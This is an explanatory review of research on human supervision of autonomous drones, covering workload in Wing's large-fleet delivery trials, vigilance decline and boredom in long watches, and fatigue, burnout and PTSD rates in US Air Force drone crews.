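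### One pilot and 76 delivery drones

Wing, a drone delivery company, already has pilots who each supervise several drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a much larger fleet would increase these pilots' workload. Six pilots each completed two 60-minute trials on the same day. The researchers excluded a seventh because of wrong simulator settings. In the first trial, each pilot had about 30 drones in flight, from 10 launch sites for three of the pilots and 24 for the other three. In the second, each had an average of 76 drones in flight, all from 24 launch sites.

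Wing's system assigns the orders and the drones fly the deliveries themselves, so these pilots don't steer. In the trials, the pilot's main decision was whether to pause the system, which stopped further drones from taking off. Pilots were supposed to pause it if a crewed aircraft came too low and too close, or if the weather turned bad. Each trial had three calm ten-minute periods, one with a single crewed aircraft to watch, one with two, and one with a change in the weather.

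The pilots wore sensors similar to those used in OFFSET, plus an eye tracker. The workload figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 or more again means overload.

| Launch sites | Average drones in flight | Workload from sensors | Workload rated by pilots | Correct answers on situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 28.5 | 24.0 | 92.6% |
| 24 | 31 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 92.6% |
| 24 | 76 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 96.3% |

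The sensor estimates were almost identical, with no significant difference in overall workload, and they never approached overload. This may be because the pilots mostly watched crewed aircraft, whose number doesn't rise with the number of deliveries. Eye tracking showed that when the pilots were looking at their displays, they spent 71 percent of the time on the one that showed crewed aircraft and 24 percent on Wing's display of its drones. They also clicked and scrolled less with the larger fleet, averaging 206 interactions per trial instead of 263.

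The high scores for situation awareness are less impressive than they look. Each trial had 18 questions, such as whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. Pilots could answer 14 of them correctly without having noticed anything unusual, because the right answer was either "no" or the name of any aircraft on the display.

The weather change was a harder test, and most pilots reacted slowly to it in the first trial. About two minutes after the update, four of the six hadn't paused deliveries, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes. The pilots did better with 76 drones, probably because they had learned to expect a weather change. A simple text slide replaced Wing's usual weather tools, so pilots may notice such changes sooner in real operations. Even so, low workload didn't guarantee that they would notice a problem in time.

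### How workload might grow with the fleet

Adams and colleagues also predicted the pilots' workload with IMPRINT Pro, an established modelling tool, using the average number of drones that were in flight during the trials. The tool normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, so the burden of monitoring 90 drones would be three times that of 30. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for someone who mainly scans a display, because people can search a larger set of objects without spending proportionally more effort. They used a logarithmic formula instead:

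w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, n is the number of drones and a is the workload of monitoring one drone. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time n doubles, and r sets how much that adds to the workload. With a single drone, ln n is zero and the workload is simply a. Based on OFFSET and an earlier project for the US aviation regulator, the researchers set r at 0.5, which gives:

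- 30 drones: w = a(1 + 0.5 × 3.40) = 2.70a
- 90 drones: w = a(1 + 0.5 × 4.50) = 3.25a

Tripling the fleet therefore raises the predicted workload by only about a fifth. Going from 50 to 100 drones adds no more predicted workload than going from one to two.

Even with this formula, the model predicted overload in every trial. Its predictions averaged 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, while the sensors measured about 29. The researchers had already dropped the assumption that each drone adds the same workload, so this failure isn't evidence against it. They attribute the error to the limits of the tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work. The trials don't confirm the logarithmic formula either, because the researchers based r on earlier projects rather than on the pilots' measured workload, which didn't rise as the formula predicts.

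The formula describes the effort of looking at drones but leaves out the effort of helping them. If each of 76 drones needed two minutes of a pilot's attention per hour of flight, they would need 152 minutes an hour in total, more than two people could provide. If each needed those two minutes only once in ten hours, the total would be about 15 minutes an hour, which one pilot could manage. The drones' reliability therefore matters at least as much as how efficiently a pilot can scan a display.

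### Do the results "debunk" the older theory?

The Wing report goes too far in concluding that its results "debunk the traditional theory" that a larger fleet harms a pilot's performance. The fan-out formula already allows one person to supervise a very large fleet if each vehicle can be left alone for long enough, and Wing's drones hardly needed their pilots. The results are better evidence against judging safety only by the number of drones per pilot, which the report says many organizations do.

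Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the workload was equal. To show that, the researchers would have had to decide how large an increase would matter and then rule out an increase that large. They calculated that six pilots gave them an 89 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They did find a small but statistically significant increase with the larger fleet during the task with two crewed aircraft. The averages in the table still make a very large increase unlikely.

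A more serious problem is that the larger fleet always came second, when the pilots knew what to expect. They rated their workload lower with 76 drones than with 30, probably because they had practiced. Practice could also have hidden an increase in the sensor estimates. Half the pilots should have started with the larger fleet.

Wing also has a commercial interest in the results. The grant came through the Universities Space Research Association, but Wing provided the pilots, the simulator and the building. Its involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the trained pilots and working interface made the trial more realistic than most. But the results apply to Wing's own system under conditions the company helped design, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

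The researchers planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to make the job harder, such as the size of the area and how widely the drones were spread. Oregon State and Wing don't appear to have published any results from it by December 2026. In 2025, Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess, also at Oregon State, published a modelling study of a similar delivery operation. In their model, the number of drones had a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands mattered more. The study fits the Wing results but adds little independent support, since it models the same kind of work and comes from the same university.

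### When a larger fleet brings more problems

The headset experiment by Xu and colleagues had the same number of pilots as the Wing study but gave a different result. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute missions, in varying order. The average workload rating on a ten-point scale rose from 4.2 with five drones to 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with fifteen. The researchers also paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots about the drones' status. Scores on these questions fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen.

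One important difference is that the pilots in this experiment had to help individual drones, for example when one lost its GPS signal, and such failures became more likely as the fleet grew. In the Wing trials, the researchers scheduled the same number of crewed aircraft and weather changes regardless of how many drones were flying. Both results make sense if the number of problems matters more than the number of vehicles. In many real operations the two will rise together, because doubling the fleet usually doubles the number of failures.

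A small fleet can also be demanding. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, from October 2025, describes a simulated wildfire in which certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting aircraft. The pilots gave commands such as takeoff, answered instructions over the radio and changed flight paths to avoid other traffic. They managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places. Wing's pilots supervised many times more drones but had far less to do for each one.

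The kind of vehicle may matter too. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people reported higher workload and lower situation awareness when they monitored autonomous aircraft for hazards than when they monitored ground vehicles. A limit measured with one kind of vehicle may therefore not apply to another.

Fleets also change size during a mission, as the OFFSET swarm did whenever batteries ran low. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined how such changes affect workload, using 34 online participants. They watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

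People tended to rate their workload higher after a small decrease in the number of drones, and lower after a small increase, than when the number stayed the same from one clip to the next. Some of the strain of a larger swarm therefore seemed to carry over, while a gradual increase seemed to help people adjust. Both effects largely disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, and accuracy fell after increases of that size. The researchers suggest adding drones a few at a time.

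The effects were modest, and spotting a missing dot for seven seconds is very different from running a mission. Participants may also have kept each rating close to their last one out of habit, although this wouldn't explain why larger changes removed the effect. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems. A sudden increase in vehicles could be worse for that work, because an operator has to understand what the new vehicles are doing as well as see them.

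None of the scheduled events in the Wing trials was a drone malfunction. The pilots knew they were in an experiment, and something happened at least every 20 minutes or so. Their low workload shows they had attention to spare, but not whether they would have noticed one faulty drone among 76 after several uneventful hours.

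## Can people keep watching when little happens?

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals during a long watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. In laboratory tasks, the decline typically appears within 30 minutes, or within as little as five if the task is very demanding. Many people have to keep watching for much longer. Gao notes in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* that regulations or the limits of automation may require someone to be present even when there is little to do.

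### How researchers measure the decline

Researchers divide a watch into blocks of perhaps 15 minutes and compare how many signals people detect in each block and how quickly they respond. They also need to count false alarms. Suppose someone detects 90 of 100 signals in the first block and 70 in the last. If false alarms have also fallen, the person may see as well as before but be more reluctant to report doubtful cases. If they haven't, the person has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Asking the person to report doubtful cases might fix the reluctance but wouldn't restore the lost ability.

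*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), a US Army study, tested 22 soldiers as they looked for threats and changes in a drone simulator. At both speeds tested, 4 and 19 events a minute, their performance began to decline after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45. Even at the slower speed, an event came every 15 seconds, which is far busier than watching a house where nobody comes or goes. The pandemic limited the number of participants. The soldiers also had to avoid caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, so a crew with coffee might stay alert longer.

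### Why attention declines

According to resource theory, which the psychologist Joel Warm developed, watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover. This would explain why people often find vigilance tasks stressful and why their performance falls faster when signals are hard to distinguish. If the theory is right, watchers need rest and clearer displays.

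A rival account is that people are understimulated. When a task demands too little, they turn their attention to other things and can't bring it back fast enough when something happens. Kelley and colleagues cite evidence that errors are most likely when demands jump while an operator is least engaged. In a stronger version of this account, mental capacity itself shrinks when there is little to do, which would mean that watchers need more to do.

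Other researchers think the decline comes partly from dull laboratory displays that give people no control. Real watchers often have breaks and other duties. In one drone simulation, people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour. The decline disappeared in a follow-up that let people destroy a threat with the mouse after detecting it. On this view, letting people act on what they see would help.

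These explanations can all be partly right. In the Army experiment, performance declined at both speeds, which doesn't clearly favour either depletion or understimulation, though 22 people are too few to rule out a difference between the speeds. Kelley and colleagues also gave some soldiers a second task and others a light visor to keep them alert, but found insufficient evidence that either helped. The soldiers were split into three groups, including one with no aid, so only a large benefit would have been easy to detect.

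### Two hours with software that makes mistakes

Supervising several aircraft is more varied than watching a dial, and the variety might help people stay attentive. In one experiment, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. The aircraft flew their routes automatically, but about twice a minute the students had to respond to something, such as a warning light or an unidentified plane.

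The students' most important job was to check images from the aircraft. In some, they counted green diamonds among other green symbols. In others, they checked that the software had marked only enemy tanks for attack. Friendly tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length. The software recommended an answer each time, and the student had to confirm or change it within 20 or 30 seconds, so this was management by consent. The recommendations were correct 87 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent for the rest.

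Accuracy with the diamonds dipped during the first hour but held up fairly well in the second. With the tanks, which were harder, students with the less reliable software kept up their accuracy for about 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Those with the more reliable software had a shorter dip. Both groups also let more images expire unopened after the first 45 minutes.

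The recovery at the end was probably a burst of effort, because the students could see on the map that the aircraft had almost finished their routes. A short test with a visible end can therefore make people's stamina look better than it is. The exact timing of the decline is uncertain because each 15-minute block had only seven to nine images of each kind, and some blocks may have had harder ones. But the students reported feeling much less engaged after the two hours. They rated the workload as fairly low and were no more distressed than before, so their attention evidently suffered without any overload.

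With the tanks, students agreed with the software less and less, especially when it was less reliable. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by relying on it more. At first, students accepted more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted too few. The researchers suggest that judging the advice had become one more task, which tired students dropped. Some students had probably also learned to distrust software that was often wrong. But their accuracy was below its starting level for most of the second hour, and it should have risen if they had learned when to distrust the software.

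Late in a watch, a tired supervisor may therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice through automation bias. However, reliance was measured crudely, by counting how often students agreed with the software. Someone who checks every image carefully will also agree with every correct recommendation.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Those students had something to do every 30 seconds or so. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports on the four-hour MIT experiment, in which people had far less to do. Hart's earlier thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), describes the experiment in detail.

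Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures spoiled the data for nine, leaving 30 people aged 19 to 32. They sat in groups of three in a mock control room, each supervising their own four vehicles. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Depending on the group, the software asked for approval of a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants had only four targets to find, and a new one became detectable at the start of each hour. They could talk, eat, read and use the internet on a second screen, but the best performer would win a $250 gift card.

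On average, participants spent 34 percent of the time watching the simulation and doing nothing else, 22 percent watching while doing something else, such as eating, and 44 percent not watching at all. Undivided attention fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by another 7 in the third, then levelled off. The video recorded where people's attention was, not which signals they missed, so this decline isn't strictly a vigilance decrement, although people can't see a signal on the screen when they're facing away from it.

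The effect on reaction times is less clear. Mastracchio and colleagues write that they "generally decreased across the 4 h", which literally means people became faster. But they say in the same sentence that attention decreased too, so they may have meant that reactions got worse. Hart gives only whole-session averages of about 9 seconds to respond to a request for a new plan, 19 to answer a message and 21 to order a search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people stop looking when little happens, but not that they respond more slowly when the system calls them.

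Hart measured the required work at 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. MIT News reports 5 percent, but that was the level the researchers had planned for the least busy group. People kept themselves busy for 11 percent of the time, about 27 minutes, which was some six times what the mission required. The three groups were about equally busy, although one had to approve new plans three times as often as another. On average, each person ordered about 180 searches and 190 new plans that the system hadn't prompted.

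Cummings suggests in MIT News that occasional busywork may keep operators engaged. Participants who worked more tended to find and destroy targets sooner. But they tracked known targets less well, because their changes interrupted software that did this best when left alone. They also answered questions about the mission less accurately. Since participants chose how much to do, the better scores may only mean that keen people both worked more and performed better. If a designer adds work to keep people alert, that work shouldn't let them disturb a system that is running well.

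### Can switching attention make up for distraction?

The person with the second-best score spent two hours of the session in a political debate, often with his back to the screen. He turned back to his vehicles once every 86 seconds on average. According to Mastracchio and colleagues, he scored only 1 percent below the winner despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. They conclude that people can manage distraction through "efficient attention switching".

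Hart's figures for the eight best performers show how differently they divided their time. A lower score is better.

| Rank | Score | Only watching | Watching while doing something else | Not watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
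| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The 1 percent gap is less impressive than it sounds. The scale ran from 0 to 8, and all eight people scored within 5 percent of the winner, including two who spent about 70 percent of the time not watching. There were only four targets, at most two of them hostile, so luck with one target could change a person's rank.

The table shows that someone could do well in this simulation without watching constantly, but it doesn't show that switching was the reason. The top eight spent 41 percent of their time not watching, close to the average for everyone. Among all participants, those who gave the simulation more undivided attention tended to do better, although the relationship was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The people who were worst at destroying hostile targets spent 56 percent of their time not watching, compared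 with 41 percent for the best.

Looking away from a distraction isn't enough either. Whenever the debater turned to his vehicles, his opponent also stopped debating, but she usually looked at a project on her laptop instead of her own vehicles. She wasn't among the top performers. Mastracchio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how often people should switch and for how long. An experiment could test whether switching helps by assigning some people to check their vehicles at set times and leaving others to their own habits.

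### Chimes that tell people when to look

The same laboratory ran something close to such an experiment. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to make other people switch attention as the debater had. Nine students each completed two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without, and the order varied between students. They wore wireless headphones, which played sets of four doorbell-like chimes in the session with alerts. The number of alerts rose and fell in a regular cycle, regardless of what was happening in the mission.

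The chimes had no significant effect on scores, how much people worked or where their attention went, though scores were somewhat lower with them. Some participants were confused to hear chimes prompting them to pay attention when they had already been working in the simulation for some time.

This was a weak test of the idea because the participants rarely needed reminding. They spent 64 percent of the time only watching and 12 percent not watching, compared with 34 and 44 percent in the earlier experiment. They were less prone to boredom than the average American, according to a questionnaire. They may also have behaved differently because each had their own camera, whereas one camera filmed all three people in the earlier control room. With nine participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, whether good or bad.

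Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the chimes may have helped the most distracted participant. His attention rose and fell with the number of alerts, and he scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with chimes, and he beat the average in that session because the average fell further than his score did. The session with chimes was also his first, so lack of practice may have lowered his score. And if the researchers checked nine people for a link between chimes and attention at the usual 5 percent threshold, they had a 37 percent chance of finding at least one by luck.

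The researchers suggest basing future alerts on what the operator is doing or what the mission requires. For example, an alert that sounds only after ten minutes without input wouldn't interrupt someone who is already working, but it also wouldn't detect someone who is clicking without thinking.

The evidence for choosing people who are naturally good at watching, rather than reminding them, is also weak. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the boredom experiment, though Cummings warns that conscientious people may hesitate to fire a weapon. Hart found that people who played video games at least weekly did worse at destroying targets. In the chimes experiment, however, the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom, and none of five personality traits predicted performance among the 131 students.

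### Problems that don't call for attention

Checking occasionally works best when one look is enough. In the MIT simulation, a button blinked when the software needed approval for a plan, and a window opened when it needed permission to fire, so an operator who had just turned away from a conversation could often see at once what to do.

Suppose instead that a fault stays on the screen until somebody notices it. If the supervisor looks every T seconds and has a probability p of recognizing the fault at each look, the average delay is:

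delay = T(1/p − 1/2)

With a look every 86 seconds, as in the debate, this gives:

- 43 seconds if every look reveals the fault (p = 1)
- just over 2 minutes if half of them do (p = 0.5)
- almost 14 minutes if one in ten does (p = 0.1)

The formula assumes that looks are evenly spaced and that missing something on one look doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. But someone who has misread a display once will probably misread it again, so the delay could be much longer. A brief event may also start and end between looks. If a man leaves a house and drives away within 20 seconds, a supervisor who glances at the video every 86 seconds will miss him about three times out of four.

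Automation can make such problems harder to notice by keeping everything else normal. In 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis. Both MIT teams cite this as an example of lost vigilance in a highly automated cockpit. The aircraft was flying properly, so its motion would not have alerted the pilots that they had missed their landing.

In the boredom experiment, the closest thing to a silent problem was a known target that moved away while the vehicles were elsewhere. After Hart adjusted for how much people worked, spending ten more percentage points of time only watching went with 1.3 more percentage points of tracking time. The benefit was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but the software already tracked known targets about 97 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

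Attention switching is therefore a reasonable way to cope with boredom when the system reliably signals that it needs help and can wait a minute or two. The MIT results don't support relying on it for faults that the system can't detect. Neither experiment measured how long bored supervisors took to find a hidden fault in a fleet that otherwise looked healthy. Some of the tank images posed a similar problem, because the software presented its wrong recommendations the same way as its correct ones. A chime could have reminded students to open an image before it expired, but they would still have had to recognize that the marked tank was friendly.

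## How common are fatigue, stress and burnout in drone crews, and what causes them?

The boredom experiment lasted only four hours, whereas drone crews do their job for years. Surveys of US Air Force crews have found high emotional exhaustion in about a quarter of full-time operators, serious psychological distress in 10 to 20 percent and signs of post-traumatic stress in roughly 2 to 6 percent. The crews mostly blame long hours, changing shifts and understaffing. Killing and witnessing deaths also seem to harm them, mainly by causing post-traumatic symptoms.

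### A tired squadron at Nellis

In spring 2005, Thompson and colleagues tested 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and 3 intelligence staff from the Predator squadron at Nellis Air Force Base. The squadron had been working around the clock at a wartime pace for more than 1,000 days. For comparison, the researchers used questionnaires from 44 crew members of AWACS radar aircraft, who also had a heavy workload and often spent long periods away from home.

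The drone crews were clearly more exhausted than the AWACS crews. On the emotional exhaustion scale of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire, drone crews averaged 24.6 on the day shift, 21.6 on the evening shift and 20.4 on the night shift, while AWACS crews averaged 15.8. These group differences accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in scores. The differences between the drone shifts were small enough to be due to chance, but the day shift may have scored highest because its 6:30 start meant getting up early.

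Fifteen of the 28 (54 percent) potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, meaning insomnia or excessive sleepiness caused by working hours. Only 3 of the 44 AWACS crew members did. The odds were about 16 times higher for the drone crews (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 63). The ratio is very uncertain, but even fourfold odds would be a large difference. These results came from questionnaires, and a doctor might have diagnosed fewer people.

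The crews slept 7.2 hours a day according to their own logs and 7.1 according to the wrist devices, but many slept badly. When the researchers counted an hour of poor sleep as 20 minutes and an hour of moderate sleep as 40, the daily total fell to between 4.4 and 5.6 hours. This weighting is crude, but the adjusted totals fit the high fatigue scores better than the raw hours do.

Everyone in the study was within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, and people who had flown more were no more tired than the rest. Under those limits, an hour at 3:00 counts the same as an hour at 15:00, regardless of how well someone slept between shifts. A manager who tracks only flying hours could therefore miss a badly tired crew.

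### How crews changed over a shift

Thompson and colleagues also compared each person before and after a shift. The last column of the table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the change over the shift explains after setting other factors aside. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both the size of the change and how consistent it was across people.

| Measure | Change over the shift | Partial eta squared |
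|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower | 0.35 |
| Fastest tenth of reactions | 7.1% slower | 0.48 |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower | 0.27 |
| Correct arithmetic answers per minute | 5.1% fewer | 0.26 |
| Self-rated alertness | Lower | 0.59 |
| Airspeed error in the simulator (pilots only) | 185% larger | 0.80 |
| Altitude error in the simulator (pilots only) | 16% smaller | 0.44 |

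For someone who normally reacts in a quarter of a second, a 10.9 percent slowdown is about 27 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the satellite link already adds about two seconds. The slowdown, which was largest in night crews, matters more as a sign of weakening attention, and the slowest reactions slowed by a larger percentage than the fastest. The researchers attributed the decline to lapses of attention, but the number of reactions longer than half a second didn't rise significantly, and even the fastest reactions slowed.

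The flying results were mixed. Pilots had 90 seconds to descend 300 feet, speed up by 5 knots and turn, all at a steady rate. After a shift, their airspeed error almost tripled, their altitude error fell and their heading error didn't change significantly. The display showed how fast the aircraft was descending and turning, but pilots had to work out how fast its speed was changing. Fatigue may have affected airspeed control first because it was harder, while practice helped with the easier tasks.

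Two-thirds of the crew members rated their work as at least moderately boring, including 92 percent of pilots and 62 percent of sensor operators. People who scored higher on a boredom questionnaire reacted more slowly both before the shift (a correlation of 0.43) and after it (0.42), and boredom scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in reaction time. But the scores weren't significantly correlated with how much a person slowed down during the shift (−0.13), so the study doesn't show that a boring shift slowed people down.

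A later study, *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018), covered 72 Reaper pilots and sensor operators, about half of an understaffed squadron that had moved from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, five days in a row. Crew members rated how well they could perform at different points in a shift, from −3 (their lowest level) to 3 (their highest), with 0 as their average.

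| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM shift | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| PM shift | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

On both shifts, people felt at their best after about three hours and below average in the last few hours. The share of pilots who were sleepy rose from about 30 percent when they arrived to 48 percent when they left, and the share of sensor operators rose from 16 to 38 percent. Some worried about falling asleep on the drive home. But the share reporting high stress fell slightly over the shift. Fatigue and stress can move in opposite directions, so a survey that covers only one may miss the other.

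### How many crew members are burned out?

The Maslach questionnaire measures three parts of burnout, which are exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a low sense of achievement. For *Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force Active Duty*, Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011) gave a 16-question version to 426 Predator and Reaper pilots and sensor operators who were on active duty or in the National Guard or Reserve.

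| | Active duty (296 people) | Guard and Reserve (130 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High exhaustion | 26% | 14% |
| High cynicism | 16% | 7% |
| Low sense of achievement | 5% | 2% |

High exhaustion meant feeling drained, used up or burned out at least once a week on average. By the questionnaire's definition, burnout combines all three parts, but news reports tend to use the word for high exhaustion alone. For example, WRVO (2011) reported on an Air Force study in which 29 percent of drone pilots said they were burned out. At most 5 percent of the active-duty operators can have had all three parts, because only 5 percent had a low sense of achievement. Most of the exhausted crew members still believed they were doing useful work and doing it well.

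Active-duty operators were more than twice as likely as the others to report high exhaustion or high cynicism. Average scores differed less, by 0.42 and 0.37 standard deviations, and Ouma and colleagues had decided to treat only differences of at least half a standard deviation as relevant to operations. Active duty therefore seems to cause serious exhaustion in a minority of people more than it wears everyone down equally.

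Few published rates are broken down by crew role. According to Counseling Today (2011), an Air Force survey of nearly 1,500 people found high operational stress in 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots and 48 percent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. A quarter of those sensor operators were also clinically distressed. WRVO reports clinical distress in 17 percent of active-duty drone pilots.

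### Did the rates fall in later surveys?

Two large surveys, in 2010 and 2012, used the same two questionnaires. The first has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and daily life over the past week. It is scored from 0 to 180, and the researchers counted 63 or more as high distress. In the second, people rate how much each of 17 post-traumatic symptoms has bothered them. It is scored from 17 to 85, and 50 or more indicates a high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

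Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, compared the two years:

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| High distress | About 20% | 10.7% |
| High risk of PTSD | 5% | 1.6% |
| Working swing or night shifts | 43% | 82% |
| Working more than 50 hours a week | 35% | 39% |
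| Aged 18 to 25 | 39% | 20% |

The rate of high distress fell by almost half between 2010 and 2012, although far more of the 2012 participants worked outside normal daytime hours. If shift work were the main cause of distress, the rate should have risen. Crews may have been coping better by 2012, but the survey had also changed. In 2010 researchers handed out paper forms at the bases, often to large groups, whereas in 2012 people answered online from their workstations. The 2012 participants were also older, and more of them were new to their posts. These changes make it impossible to say how much of the improvement was real.

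Nonresponse could also have skewed the results. If the half of the crews who didn't answer the 2012 survey were distressed at twice the rate of those who did, the true rate would be about 16 percent. *Reassessment of Occupational Health Among U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, 2017) describes a later survey of health habits that reached 1,161 operators but had a response rate of 40 percent.

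The rate of post-traumatic symptoms also depends heavily on how researchers count them. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reported that 4.3 percent of 1,084 operators met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The 2012 survey reported 1.6 percent, but the two papers probably analyse largely the same answers, because their participants' ages, ranks and marital status are almost identical. The 2012 figure includes people with a total score of 50 or more, while the 2014 figure includes people with the required combination of symptoms, some of whom scored as low as 37.

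*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) gives a higher figure, 6.15 percent of 715 operators. The study used a newer definition of PTSD and included only people who had watched at least one traumatic event live, so the higher figure doesn't show that PTSD had become more common.

More recent research doesn't make the trend clear either. *Sources of Stress and Psychological Health Outcomes for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* (2021) covers 331 pilots, 137 sensor operators and 103 intelligence operators. It reports that high stress continued to raise the risk of burnout and distress, and that the sources of stress differed between the three jobs. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress among U.S. Air Force* (2025) treats burnout as a step between stress at work and psychological distress. On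 this view, burnout can warn commanders to act before clinical distress develops.

### Why do medical records show fewer problems?

Surveys and medical records give very different rates of PTSD in drone operators. In a survey by Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 4.3 percent met the symptom criteria. They cite a review of electronic military records in which less than 1 percent had been diagnosed with PTSD and treated for it. The same review found that mental health problems were about as common in drone operators as in pilots of crewed aircraft who deploy to war zones.

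False positives explain part of the gap between surveys and records. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 crew members have PTSD. A questionnaire that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 990 will flag about 39 people, or 3.9 percent. So even a good questionnaire can give a rate of about 4 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. Tiredness could easily cause false positives, because a rotating night shift can produce all five of the symptoms that operators reported most often: feeling distant from others, sleeping badly, irritability, trouble concentrating and loss of interest in activities. But most of the people who met the full criteria also had disturbing memories of a military experience, which fatigue doesn't explain.

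Medical records also miss people who avoid doctors. Air Force policy disqualifies crew members from flying duties if they have a physical or psychological condition that could impair their performance, so someone who speaks honestly to a doctor can lose their job. Ouma and colleagues cite earlier research in which distressed operators were very unlikely to seek mental health care because they feared for their careers. The crew members who told Sixta Rinehart that they feared for their security clearances had a similar reason to keep quiet. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, although some people may not trust a survey emailed by their commander.

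Selection also lowers the rates. Crew members have to pass medical examinations before they fly and at intervals afterwards, and Thompson and colleagues note that sleep disorders are disqualifying. The people in these studies therefore started out healthier than average, and those who became seriously ill may have left before anyone surveyed them. Even so, 4 of the 28 crew members at Nellis gave questionnaire answers that pointed to other sleep disorders, such as insomnia or disturbed breathing, compared with none of the 44 AWACS crew members.

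The records probably give a minimum. Anonymous surveys give a better estimate of how many people have symptoms, but they can't show how many are ill.

### Is it the work or the war?

In the 2010 survey, the main sources of stress that crews named were:

- long hours and too few staff
- rotating shifts
- combining combat duty with life at home
- badly designed workstations and inefficient software
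- staying vigilant over a continuous flow of video and sound

In 2012, respondents named low staffing, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Combat wasn't among the top answers in either survey. In the survey by Ouma and colleagues, just over half of the operators attributed a moderate to large part of their stress to shift work.

People who don't fire weapons report similar problems. The Global Hawk carries no weapons, so firing missiles can't explain why its sensor operators were so stressed. *Occupational Health Screenings of U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Drone) Operators* (Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, 2014) describes research on intelligence analysts who support drone missions and routinely see casualties on screen. These analysts, too, most often named long hours, shift work, workload, staffing, training and problems with leadership.

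A comparison of active-duty units with part-time Guard and Reserve units supports the same conclusion. Both flew armed drones and worked day, evening and night shifts in similar proportions, but active-duty operators were more exhausted. They reported longer hours, uncertain careers, unpopular locations and assignments they hadn't chosen. Ouma and colleagues report that 57 percent of active-duty operators worked more than 50 hours a week, compared with 20 percent of Guard and Reserve operators, but the size of this difference is uncertain because the active-duty figures add up to 109 percent. If the other two categories are correct, the true figure is about 48 percent. Age may also explain some of the difference in exhaustion, since about half of the Guard and Reserve operators were over 40 and the active-duty group was much younger.

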